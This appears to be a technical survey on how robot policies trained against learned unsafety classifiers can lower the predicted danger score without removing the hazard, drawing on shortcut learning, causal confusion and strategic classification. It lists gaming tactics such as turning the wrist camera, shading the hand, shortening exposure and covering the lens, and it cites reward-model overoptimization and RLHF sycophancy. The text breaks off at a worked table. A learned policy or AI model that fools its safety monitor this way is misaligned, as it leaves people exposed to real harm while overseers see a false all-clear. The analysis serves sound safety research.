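# Shortcut features in learned unsafety classifiers and policies that change the cue but keep the hazard

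## Unsafety classifiers, constrained control and the features they learn

An unsafety classifier is a learned model that takes a camera image, a robot's state or an action the robot is about to perform, and scores how likely it is to be hazardous. Engineers train such models because many hazards, such as a bag of sweets about to spill, are hard to define with rules. They can use the score to penalize the robot during training or to block its actions while it works. But the classifier may respond to a feature that only happened to accompany danger in its training examples, such as an object's position in the image. A robot trained to keep the score low can then change that feature without removing the hazard.

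*Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that cuts meat with an electric carving knife at a table it shares with a worker. A color camera hangs above the table, and an off-the-shelf network finds 21 landmarks on any human hand in the image. If a landmark falls inside a warning zone in the image, the arm stops. Only the hand detection is learned; the engineers set the warning zone. The system uses the hand's position in a two-dimensional image as a proxy for the actual hazard, which is contact between blade and hand in three-dimensional space.

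*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to make the whole safety judgment. Its Safe-Guard module takes the current camera images, the arm's own position readings, the next short sequence of motor commands, and a predicted image of their result, and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. Its training data includes hazards such as a knife moving toward a person's hand. Suppose the meat-cutting arm had a module like this.

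The *state* is the full physical situation, including where the blade, the hand and the meat are and how fast each moves. The *observation* is the sensor data, here images and joint angles. Different states can produce nearly the same observation. For example, a hand touching the blade and a hand some way behind it may look alike from a single side camera. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The *reward* is a number that measures progress on the task at each step, such as meat cut cleanly, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase total reward. The *hazard* is the blade touching the hand. The *true cost* of a step is 1 if the hazard is present and 0 otherwise, and the *predicted cost* is the classifier's score. A *missed hazard* is hazardous behavior that the classifier scores as safe.

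### From labels to a decision

To build the training set, Shan and colleagues perturbed expert motions, executed every variant and labeled each one by what physically happened. An example is risky if a knife touches a person's hand, an unintended collision occurs or an object is dropped. A near miss or task failure alone does not make it risky. This gave 25,434 examples, 7,392 of them risky. Training then adjusts the network to raise its score on risky examples and lower it on safe ones.

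Other papers train the classifier differently. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) trains a failure classifier to score safe images above a positive margin δ and unsafe ones below −δ. Any score below zero counts as failure. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator labels whole stretches of behavior, and a stretch is unsafe if any moment in it is. Each moment gets the label of its stretch. The classifier then assigns a cost of 1 to any moment whose estimated probability of being safe is below one half.

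A threshold turns the score into a decision. Safe-Guard scores each command and the run of commands as a whole, then refuses the run if the highest score reaches the threshold. The factory robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It halts when a network estimates from 3D sensor data that more than 0.1% of a stop zone is occupied. Lowering a threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false alarms, and it helps little when the classifier's score depends on the wrong feature. If a hand at the blade scores 0.02 because a cue that usually accompanies danger is absent, a threshold low enough to catch it would stop the arm nearly all the time.

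On 1,352 examples kept out of training, Safe-Guard reached 92.1% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on risky examples and its accuracy on safe ones. Plain accuracy can be misleading here, since a model that called everything in the full dataset safe would be right 71% of the time. With the module switched on, hazardous trials in simulation fell from 27.0% to 10.8%. These classifiers are therefore useful, but the possibility of shortcuts raises the question of what the 10.8% rate would become if the policy had trained against the score.

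### A cost to keep within a budget

One use of the score is as a cost during training. The designer wants as much reward as possible, provided that average predicted cost stays within a *cost budget* d:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\hat c}(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward under policy π and $J_{\hat c}(\pi)$ is the expected predicted cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the standard statement, which goes back to Altman's work on constrained decision processes in the 1990s. The usual way to solve it is to fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ that is never negative:

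$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_{\hat c}(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_{\hat c}(\pi)-d)\bigr\}$$

Training updates the policy to increase the expression on the left, while the rule on the right adjusts λ, the weight on predicted cost. λ rises as long as average predicted cost exceeds the budget, which increases the penalty on flagged behavior, and falls once the average drops below the budget, which gives reward more relative weight. The constant α sets how fast λ changes.

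*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned cost. Its safety head, a small network, predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step, and the cost of a trajectory is the mean of the 16 highest predictions. The budget for the average cost is 0.2, and the step size α for updating λ is 0.05. If a batch of trajectories averages 0.5, λ rises by 0.015, and if it averages 0.1, λ falls by 0.005. Because the budget applies to the average, it doesn't rule out any single event. If one trajectory in ten scored 1.0 and the rest scored 0.1, the batch would average 0.19 and still pass.

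The policy update uses only predicted cost, not true cost. In *SafeDojo* the two are completely separate during training, because the policy trains inside a learned video model where no physical contact can occur. In the paper's tests, the method still raised the rate of tasks completed without a collision 8.25 percentage points above the best alternative on the simulated benchmark with obstacles near the target. But that success depends on predicted and true cost rising and falling together for the new policy as they did for the old data.

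Stooke and colleagues showed that the multiplier λ behaves like a controller that only adds up past error, so costs overshoot the budget and oscillate during training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that multiplier-based penalties often leave some violations in place or make the robot too cautious. A shortcut feature is a different problem from failing to meet the budget, because a policy can meet the budget perfectly and still be dangerous.

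A policy can also keep its cost low by doing very little. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated race cars with the simulator's real collision count as the cost, and added scores from CLIP, a general model that rates how well an image matches a phrase, such as a description of a car about to crash. None of the evaluated policies completed the route, and lower cost largely reflected less distance driven. The CLIP scores also did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision. CLIP had no training on danger labels, so this result is little evidence about a classifier like Safe-Guard, but it is a reason not to assume that a danger score computed from images must contain information about the danger.

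### A filter on actions

The other use does not change the training objective. A *safety filter* is a controller that replaces a proposed action when a model predicts that the action leads to a hazard. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) divide it into a monitor that checks each action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a scheme for intervening. Some filters switch to the fallback. Others compute the permitted action closest to the one the task policy proposed, which gives smoother motion. Safe-Guard switches to a fallback. When it refuses a sequence of commands, the arm retreats a short distance, and in simulation three refusals in a row trigger a protective stop.

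A good monitor has to predict failures before they happen. Nakamura and colleagues had a simulated arm lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one dangerous sequence, their failure classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28, when the blocks had already fallen. A second function, computed from the classifier and a learned model of how the scene evolves, flagged the sequence at step 14, when the blocks began to tip and no action could keep them from falling. Over 50 trials, a filter using this function cut the toppling rate from 36% to 20%.

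Filters can carry a mathematical guarantee. According to Wang and colleagues, a system that starts within the safe region stays safe if the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor and the fallback always passes. With a learned monitor, the safe region is whatever the monitor represents as safe. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this, saying the guarantee is only that the robot will do its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world."

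### Shortcut features and causal confusion

The labels used to train a classifier mark which examples were hazardous but not why, so the classifier may learn a correlate instead of the hazard. A *correlate*, or cue, is a feature that tends to occur with the hazard in the data without being the hazard. Suppose the person who staged the dangerous examples for the cutting arm always reached in from the left. Then "hand on the left of the image" would predict the label about as well as "hand at the blade", and it would be easier to compute.

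Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave older observations of this kind the name "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their toy example, a small network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. A *shortcut feature* is a correlate of the label that a trained model relies on but that stops being informative when conditions change.

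Relying on a shortcut leads to two opposite errors. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that several image classifiers label a photo of a bird feeder "hummingbird" even when no bird is visible. An unsafety classifier makes the same kind of error when it raises a false alarm because the cue is present without the hazard. Geirhos and colleagues cite the reverse case, in which a network fails to recognize a cow on a beach because the usual grass is missing. For an unsafety classifier, this means missing a hazard because the cue is absent, which is the error that leads to injuries.

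A closely related idea from robot learning is *causal confusion*, in which a model learns to depend on a feature that predicts the label but does not determine it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human. Its camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light and the braking go together almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. The same network with the dashboard masked out learns to brake for pedestrians. An intervention would expose the error, since switching the light on by hand would not change the human driver's braking.

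Shortcut learning describes what happens when conditions change. In the brake-light case, they change because the learner is now the one acting. The same applies to a policy under an unsafety classifier, because the robot's movements determine which images the classifier has to score.

Larger datasets have not solved either problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large robot policy on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and a different instruction filmed from viewpoint B. Given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first, because the policy had tied the action to the viewpoint and ignored the words. Xing and colleagues trace such failures to robot datasets that combine many narrow collections, each with its own scenes and cameras, so that irrelevant features correlate with relevant ones. In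 *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe causal confusion as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. They report that each known instance has its own fix and that researchers have not shown any of these fixes to transfer. They also note a dissenting view, which rejects the causal label and attributes the problem to feedback between a learner's actions and its later inputs. All this evidence concerns policies, and these experiments did not test an unsafety classifier. However, a classifier trained on a few staged scenes has data with the same defect, so it is reasonable to expect the same failure.

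### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

Classifiers are usually checked by their accuracy on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training. Suppose that in 98% of examples, the hand is on the left if it is at the blade and on the right if it is not. A classifier that responds only to left and right will then score about 98% on held-out data. Testing it on ten times as many examples from the same source will only make that estimate more precise. The test measures how often the hand's side matches the hazard under the original conditions, but the shortcut causes errors only when the two don't match.

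A model with better held-out scores can still behave worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving-simulator results for two imitators, only one of which received the car's recent path as an extra input. That imitator predicted the human's held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). It also averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though with a wide spread.

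Some held-out tests rule out particular shortcuts. The benchmark of Shan and colleagues includes 101 pairs in which the scene is identical and only the proposed motion differs, so a classifier that relied only on background or lighting would have to give both members of a pair the same score. A classifier could still rely on cues within the motion, because the risky examples came from deliberately disturbed movements, which may be more likely to cause accidents in the dataset than smoother dangerous movements.

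Chirra and colleagues prove that, under their idealized classifier, any policy that meets the budget on predicted cost also meets it on true cost, because the only possible errors are false alarms. The proof assumes that the labeled data cover every combination of state and action. That isn't possible for a robot working from camera images, and in the combinations without labels, a shortcut feature can fail to predict the hazard.

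### Three links from a shortcut to a hazard

*Correlate manipulation* is behavior that lowers the classifier's score by changing a correlate of the hazard while the hazard remains. A policy learns it only if the classifier uses the correlate, the policy can change that correlate through its own actions, and training makes the policy do so, which is why a flawed classifier does not by itself make a robot dangerous.

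A classifier can rely on a shortcut feature without the policy learning to exploit it. For example, the classifier might depend heavily on the room's lighting, which the cutting arm cannot change. But if it relies on where the hand appears in the image, and the camera is on the arm's wrist, turning the wrist can move the hand from the left of the image to the right while the blade stays just as close. Whether the policy learns to do this depends on how the robot uses the classifier's score. A filter added after training does not affect the policy's weights. If the score is instead used as a penalty during training, with weight λ, it pushes the policy toward turning the wrist whenever λ is above zero and the turn loses less reward than moving the knife away.

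Much of the evidence on the effect of training comes from other *learned judges*, meaning learned models whose scores train or restrict a policy. These include success detectors, which score whether a task is done, and reward models, which score how good the behavior is. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a reward model for a simulated reaching arm that ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs of trajectories correctly. A policy trained on that model reached the target in 10.0% of trials, against 82.7% for a policy trained on the true reward, yet the model scored the failing policy far higher. The model was trained on task preferences rather than danger, but the result still shows that optimizing against a learned score can lead a policy to behavior that the score misjudges. The incentive may be weaker under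 a cost budget. A policy trained on a reward model always gains from a higher score, whereas a cost budget gives no reason to lower average predicted cost further once it is under d. A policy that can easily meet the budget by actually avoiding hazards therefore has little incentive to find other ways to meet it.

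## When changing a cue leaves the danger in place

The cutting arm can get the same low unsafety score by turning its wrist camera or by withdrawing the knife, but only withdrawing the knife removes the danger. Whether changing a cue also changes the hazard depends on how the two are causally related.

### Three reasons a cue can accompany a hazard

The robot's action, the hazard, the correlate and the classifier's score can be drawn as four points in a graph. An arrow from one point to another means that changing the first can change the second. The action has arrows to the hazard, because the arm can move the knife, and to the correlate, because the arm can move the camera. The correlate has an arrow to the score. The training data do not determine how the correlate and the hazard are connected.

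Setting the correlate directly is an *intervention*. The notation do(X = x) means that something outside the usual process fixes X at x, so the usual causes of X no longer affect it. In the causal graph, the intervention removes the arrows into X but keeps those from X to its effects.

The cue may be an effect of the hazard. When a robot's blade hits something, the jolt shakes the wrist camera, so a classifier could learn to detect contact from the shaking image. If a policy stiffens the wrist, the image stays steady even when the blade touches a person's hand, and the classifier may miss the contact.

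The correlate and the hazard may instead share a cause. In the staged examples, one person's choices determined both whether the hand was at the blade and which side it came from. Suppose half of the images are hazardous and the hand's side matches the label in 98% of each half. Then only 2% of the images with the hand on the right are hazardous. Now let the policy turn the camera so that the hand always appears on the right:

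$$P(\text{hazard}\mid X=\text{right})=0.02,\qquad P(\text{hazard}\mid do(X=\text{right}))=0.50$$

Half of the images are still hazardous, and all of them now look safe.

The correlate may instead cause the hazard. A fast blade leaves the worker less time to pull away, so speed makes contact more likely. A policy that slows the blade to lower its unsafety score therefore also reduces the danger. The reduction may be smaller than expected from the data if fast cutting also happened to coincide with crowded tables.

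In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same distinction for any measure that someone optimizes. They call setting the measure directly "metric manipulation" and point out that it does not matter how the goal was related to the measure beforehand. That is why the shaking image and the hand's side have the same result for the person at the table. Reward models for language systems have the same weakness, although they judge the quality of answers rather than danger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to use length, and optimizing against it produces longer answers that are no better.

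Ashton, in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), tested whether learning algorithms mistake a cue of this kind for a cause. A simulated dog must decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. Air pressure determines both the barometer reading and the coming weather, and the dog can press a button that sets the reading to high without changing the weather. When the dog could not observe the pressure, DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, learned to press the button in all 10 training runs. A2C, which learns only from what its current policy does, never did. Pressing was a mistake because the reward depended on the real weather, and DQN's average reward was 2.05, compared with 4.15 for A2C. An unsafety classifier reverses this incentive because its penalty depends on the cue. Changing the cue can then be the best available action, and a better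 algorithm should find it more reliably.

### Improvement and gaming

Most of the theory comes from *strategic classification*, the study of people who change their features because a classifier will judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can fill the attic with unread books.

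Not every such change is a trick, however. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company that favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired will improve. If skilled engineers merely tend to contribute, the extra contributions change the prediction and nothing else. Miller and colleagues treat each adaptation as an intervention on the person's features. They speak of *improvement* when the intervention changes the true outcome for the better, and of *gaming* when it changes only the prediction. Formally, the improvement that a classifier f induces is

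$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}_U\bigl[\,Y_{X:=\Delta(x,f)}(U)-Y(U)\,\bigr]$$

Here U is all the background factors that make a person who they are, Y(U) is the outcome without adaptation, and Δ(x, f) is the set of features that a person with features x adopts in response to f. The first term is therefore the counterfactual outcome the same person would have had with the changed features. The classifier is said to induce improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. This is a little crude, since a classifier that nobody reacts to also has an I(f) of zero.

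For a robot, U includes where the worker reaches and how the meat lies, and the outcome is the true cost. The improvement from a classifier is the true cost under a policy trained without it minus the true cost under the policy trained with it, averaged over the same conditions. If predicted cost falls and true cost does not, the policy has gamed the classifier. In simulation, an engineer can measure the improvement by running both policies from the same starting state. At a real table, no two reaches are identical, so the engineer has to compare the policies statistically.

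Average improvement can hide episodes in which the danger remains. Suppose that in 100 dangerous situations the trained policy withdraws the knife 60 times and turns the camera 40 times. Average improvement is well above zero, but the classifier misses 40 hazards. Miller and colleagues also define improvement for individuals with given features. Correlate manipulation is closer to this definition because it concerns what happened in a particular episode.

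Relying on a non-causal cue doesn't always lead to gaming, as Miller and colleagues show with a small example. A feature x causes the outcome y, and y causes a second feature z. The classifier uses only z. A matrix C gives the cost of changing x and z, separately and together. The best response raises z by C₁₁ and changes x by −C₁₂, so the outcome improves by −C₁₂. With C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.75, changing both features together has a lower cost than changing z alone, and the outcome improves by 0.75 even though the classifier doesn't use x. In the arm example, if an engineer bolts the camera down so that the hand leaves the left of the image only when the blade withdraws, a classifier with a shortcut feature can still produce a safe policy.

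### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues' main theorem concerns a designer with a procedure that takes data and the costs of changing each feature, and either returns a classifier that induces improvement or correctly reports that none exists. They prove that the designer could use this procedure to find out which way causation runs.

The procedure can reveal the direction of a direct causal link between two variables, such as the shaking image and contact with the blade. We treat contact as the outcome, make the shaking effortless to change and everything else too difficult to change, and then run the procedure. If shaking causes contact, some classifier can induce improvement, so the procedure must return one. Otherwise, contact causes shaking, changing the shaking cannot help, and the procedure must report failure. Running the procedure once per link gives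 the direction of every link. The proof assumes that we know which variables are linked and that, wherever one variable causes another, some change to the cause improves the effect. Passively collected data generally cannot determine these directions, so such data alone are generally not enough to design good incentives.

This is discouraging for an engineer with a folder of labeled images, but Miller and colleagues do not present it as an impossibility result. A roboticist is also better placed than a bank, because she can turn the camera and check whether the hand is any farther from the blade, and because much of the causal structure is plain physics. But a neural network's inputs are pixels, and she has no list of the features it has formed from them. She may know that camera angle does not cause injuries and still not know that her classifier depends on it. A trained policy can help,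 since the cues it changes are candidates for testing. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, describes a similar result for linear regression, where people's strategic behavior helps the designer learn which variables are causal.

### Where the comparison with people is loose

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, the person knows the classifier and works out the best response to it, but a policy in training can adapt to a classifier without any representation of it. The policy's behavior varies from trial to trial, and some variants happen to tilt the camera. Those variants receive a smaller penalty, so the update makes them more common. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) describes a thought experiment in which a camera operator can reframe a scene, guided only by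 a model that separates pictures of cows from pictures of camels. If the model can use backgrounds more easily than animals, the operator may end up filming parts of the scene that contain no animal. The paper studies a learned judge that scores how closely behavior resembles an expert's, not how dangerous it is, but the mechanism is the same whatever the judge scores.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines incentives without referring to intentions. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the action's influence on that variable would matter to the utility when separated from everything else the action does. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. For the arm, a path runs from the action through the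 camera angle to the predicted cost, but none runs through the ceiling lights if the arm cannot affect them. Drawing the graph therefore rules out some cues before training, but as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show how strong the remaining incentives are.

Optimal policies are also an idealization. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the field for treating people's responses as instantaneous and studies what happens when both sides learn over time. If the designer updates the classifier faster than the other side adapts, the order of the game reverses and the designer responds to the other side. Robot policies also learn over time. Training may end before a policy finds the manipulation, or the policy may never try the movement that would reveal it, so an incentive in the graph is a reason to look for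 a behavior but doesn't prove that it will appear.

### When manipulation costs less than safety

Hardt and colleagues assign a cost to each change of features. In their model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person changes features only if some change that leads to acceptance has a cost below 2.

The same reasoning works for a policy that pays λ for each unit of predicted cost. Let k be the reward a behavior gives up and δ the amount by which it lowers the score. The behavior beats carrying on as before when k < λδ. With subscript m for manipulating the cue and s for removing the hazard, manipulation is the better choice of the two when

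$$k_m-\lambda\delta_m\;<\;k_s-\lambda\delta_s$$

If changing the cue and removing the hazard lower the score equally, λ cancels and the condition becomes $k_m<k_s$, meaning that changing the cue gives up less reward than removing the hazard. Raising the penalty then doesn't help, because it strengthens the policy's incentive to lower the score but turning the camera still gives up less reward.

A classifier usually responds partly to the hazard and partly to the cue. Suppose it gives working with the blade near the hand a score of 0.9. Turning the camera lowers the score to 0.4 and the task reward by 0.5, while withdrawing lowers the score to 0 and the task reward by 3. If the penalty weight λ is below 1, the best choice is to do neither. Between 1 and 6.25 it is best to turn the camera, and above 6.25 it is best to withdraw, so a large enough fixed penalty does work here.

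A cost budget may never produce a penalty that large. With a budget of 0.4, turning the camera every time already satisfies the constraint, so λ stops rising. Under a stricter budget of 0.2, the policy gives up the least reward by turning the camera in half of the episodes and withdrawing in the other half. Predicted cost then averages 0.2, but the hazard remains in half of all episodes. These numbers are invented, but any budget on an average allows such a mixture.

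*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can manipulate, improve or do nothing when a firm accepts any score above a threshold. Improvement takes more effort than manipulation but tends to raise the score further. People just below the threshold always manipulate, because a small and uncertain boost is likely to be enough. When improvement takes too much effort, nobody improves, and moving the threshold only changes who manipulates. When it takes less effort, and under some further assumptions about the population, a stricter threshold does lead more people to improve.

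If this carries over to robots, manipulation should be most common in situations that the classifier only just flags, and tightening the classifier is probably the wrong first step when safe behavior greatly reduces task performance. Unlike the firm, robot engineers write the reward and mount the camera, so they can directly change how much the robot loses by behaving safely and how hard manipulation is.

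### Six behaviors near the hand

A behavior counts as correlate manipulation only if it lowers the score by changing a correlate and leaves the hazard in place. In each of the following cases, we assume that the arm is working with its blade close to the hand and that the classifier relies on the cue being changed.

*Backing away* is an improvement because it increases the distance between the blade and the hand. It also changes the hand's position in the image, which may be the only thing the classifier responds to, so a policy can act safely even when the classifier scores it for the wrong reason.

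Tilting the camera is the simplest form of correlate manipulation because it changes the score without changing the hazard. The sensor still works, and each image accurately shows what is in front of the lens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "tampering" only for changes that push the relation between the scene and the observation outside its intended range, and gives an agent turning its head as an example of variation that is often permissible. A wrist camera is supposed to move, so this behavior is hard to forbid outright.

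*Casting a shadow* over the hand also changes the cue without removing the danger, if the classifier finds hands by their brightness. Here the arm changes the scene rather than the viewpoint, but the blade is as close as before. If the shadow also kept the worker from seeing the blade, however, the hand's brightness would be a cause of the hazard as well as a cue for it. By darkening the hand, the policy would then lower the score while making an injury more likely.

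If a classifier responds to motion blur, a policy that slows the arm down is at most partly manipulating it. Blur is harmless, but speed causes both the blur and part of the danger, so slowing down reduces both. The score may still fall too far. Once the arm is slow enough for a sharp image, blur gives no more information about the danger, and a carving knife moving slowly against a hand is still a hazard. Removing the blur by shortening the camera's exposure, while keeping the arm's speed the same, would be manipulation.

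*Working only in dim hours* is a harder case. If dark images score low, a policy that controls its own schedule can lower its average score by choosing when to work. It changes no correlate, since the light fades whether or not the arm runs. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) studies the human counterpart, in which people respond to a classifier by deciding whether to apply. Manheim and Garrabrant also separate selection from intervention. If the dim hours in the data were safer because fewer people were at the table, choosing those hours reduces danger, while switching off the lamp at noon would not. If they only looked safer because of how the images were collected, the hazard remains and the classifier misses it. Choosing dim hours is not correlate manipulation by the definition, but an evaluation that counts missed hazards should include it.

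*Covering the lens* is also best kept separate. It breaks the connection between the scene and the image, so every cue disappears along with the evidence of the hazard. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* would classify it as tampering with the input. It could be called the extreme case of casting a shadow, but the distinction is useful in practice because a simple check for a blank image catches a covered lens and misses a shadow or a tilt. A policy that steers by the same camera also loses its own view when it covers the lens, which lowers its reward. That deterrent is absent when the classifier has its own camera, as with the one above the meat-cutting table.

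### Is this only classifier error under new conditions?

A skeptic could object that none of this needs a causal graph, and for any single image the objection is correct. Classifiers make mistakes on images unlike their training data, such as tilted views, and the remedy is more varied data. Whether the classifier misses a hazard because a lamp failed or because the arm turned the camera, the picture and the wrong score can be the same.

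A failing lamp changes images without regard to the score, so some scores rise and others fall, but training moves a policy toward whatever lowers the score, including hazards the classifier misses. The causal account also identifies in advance which features are at risk. They are the ones the action can affect other than through the hazard, whereas "conditions may change" applies equally to everything in the image.

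*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) makes the difference precise. When people change features that do not affect the outcome, each case that moves keeps its old label. The rate of bad outcomes at a given feature value becomes a mixture of the rates at the values its cases originally had, which is how "hand on the right" went from 2% hazardous to 50%. When people change only features that cause the outcome, and those features are independent of any unobserved causes, the rate at each value stays the same and only the frequency of each value changes. For example, when an arm learns to keep 40 centimeters from the hand, that distance becomes more common but no more dangerous.

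More data from the original table alone would not correct this, since the 2% no longer applies. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that the original data would be enough to build the best possible classifier on non-causal features if the designer knew exactly how each case would change in response to the classifier, but nobody knows that for a policy still in training. They also tested classifiers on card-fraud data with simulated responses. A standard classifier reached 66.7% accuracy, one that anticipated changes in features but treated outcomes as fixed reached 78.4%, and one that modeled changes in both reached 86.6%. Fraud detection differs greatly from robot safety, but the result suggests that anticipating adaptation is a different task from fitting the original data well.

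In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) study what happens as adaptation gets stronger. In their model, a hidden factor affects the outcome and also produces the spurious feature. They prove that once people can adapt enough, some classifier using only causal features makes no errors, and that it still makes none however much further they adapt. The proof assumes, among other things, that a limited change in the causal features can guarantee a good outcome whatever the hidden factor is. For the arm, the hidden factor might be whether the worker is about to reach forward, and safety would be guaranteed at a distance from which no reach can touch the blade. A classifier that flags anything closer would raise many false alarms at first, but they would disappear as the policy learned to stay beyond that distance.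 If the classifier used a shortcut feature, the policy could put the extra effort into changing the cue instead.

Góis and colleagues find that when the assumptions fail, a classifier restricted to causal features loses whatever information the other features could have contributed. Their experiments use only synthetic data. Restricting a classifier this way is harder with camera images. A bank can read an applicant's income from a form and ignore the rest, but an image has no entry for the distance between blade and hand. A classifier that works from pixels has to infer that distance from size, position, shadow and blur, and the arm may be able to change all of these.

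## How optimization selects hazards the classifier misses

A classifier that misjudges one kind of motion does limited harm while that motion stays rare. But training uses the classifier's scores to change how often the robot makes each motion. For one common form of training, a short formula gives the new frequencies.

### Reweighting the initial policy

Treat one complete run of the cutting arm as a single behavior b, and let π₀(b) be its probability before training. An engineer rewards task progress r(b), subtracts the predicted cost ĉ(b) with a fixed weight λ, and adds a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

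$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_b \pi(b)\,\bigl[r(b)-\lambda\hat c(b)\bigr]\;-\;\beta\sum_b \pi(b)\ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy shifts probability onto behaviors that used to be rare. Engineers often include it when they fine-tune a policy that already works. A large β weakens optimization by keeping the policy near its starting point, while a small β lets the policy move far for a modest gain.

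To solve the problem, write u(b) for r(b) − λĉ(b) and define

$$\pi^*(b)=\frac{\pi_0(b)\,e^{u(b)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{u(b)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). β ln Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. Training therefore multiplies each behavior's initial probability by exp((r − λĉ)/β) and uses Z to rescale the results so they sum to one, a formula that does not include the true cost.

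*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to explain why language models agree more with users' false beliefs after training on human preferences. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on robot arms trained against learned judges of task success. The derivation doesn't depend on what the judge scores, so it also applies to an unsafety classifier.

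Now take a class C of behaviors, such as all missed hazards, with initial share p₀(C). Its share after training is

$$p_\beta(C)=p_0(C)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{u/\beta}\mid C]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{u/\beta}]}\;\approx\;p_0(C)\left(1+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[u\mid C]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[u]}{\beta}\right)$$

where the approximation holds for large β. Under weak optimization, then, a class grows exactly when its mean r − λĉ exceeds the mean over everything the initial policy does. Missed hazards do not have to score better than safe behavior. If the initial policy does many things that the classifier flags, the overall mean is low, and almost anything unflagged will grow.

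Under strong optimization, the exponential favors the highest-scoring members of a class, so the class mean becomes a poor predictor of whether the class will become more or less common. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of that change as optimization gets stronger. For the arm, a kind of hazard that the classifier usually catches could become less common at first, then more common as the policy shifts to the few variants the classifier misses.

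### An example with a 95% accurate classifier

Suppose the initial policy does one of three things when a hand is near the meat. It may withdraw the knife and cut around the hand, which is slow. It may cut straight past the hand, which the classifier flags. Or it may make nearly the same cut with the wrist turned, so the hand appears on the side of the image the classifier associates with safety.

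| Behavior | Initial share | r | ĉ | True cost | r − 2ĉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe detour | 40% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Visible hazard | 55% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Missed hazard | 5% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 |

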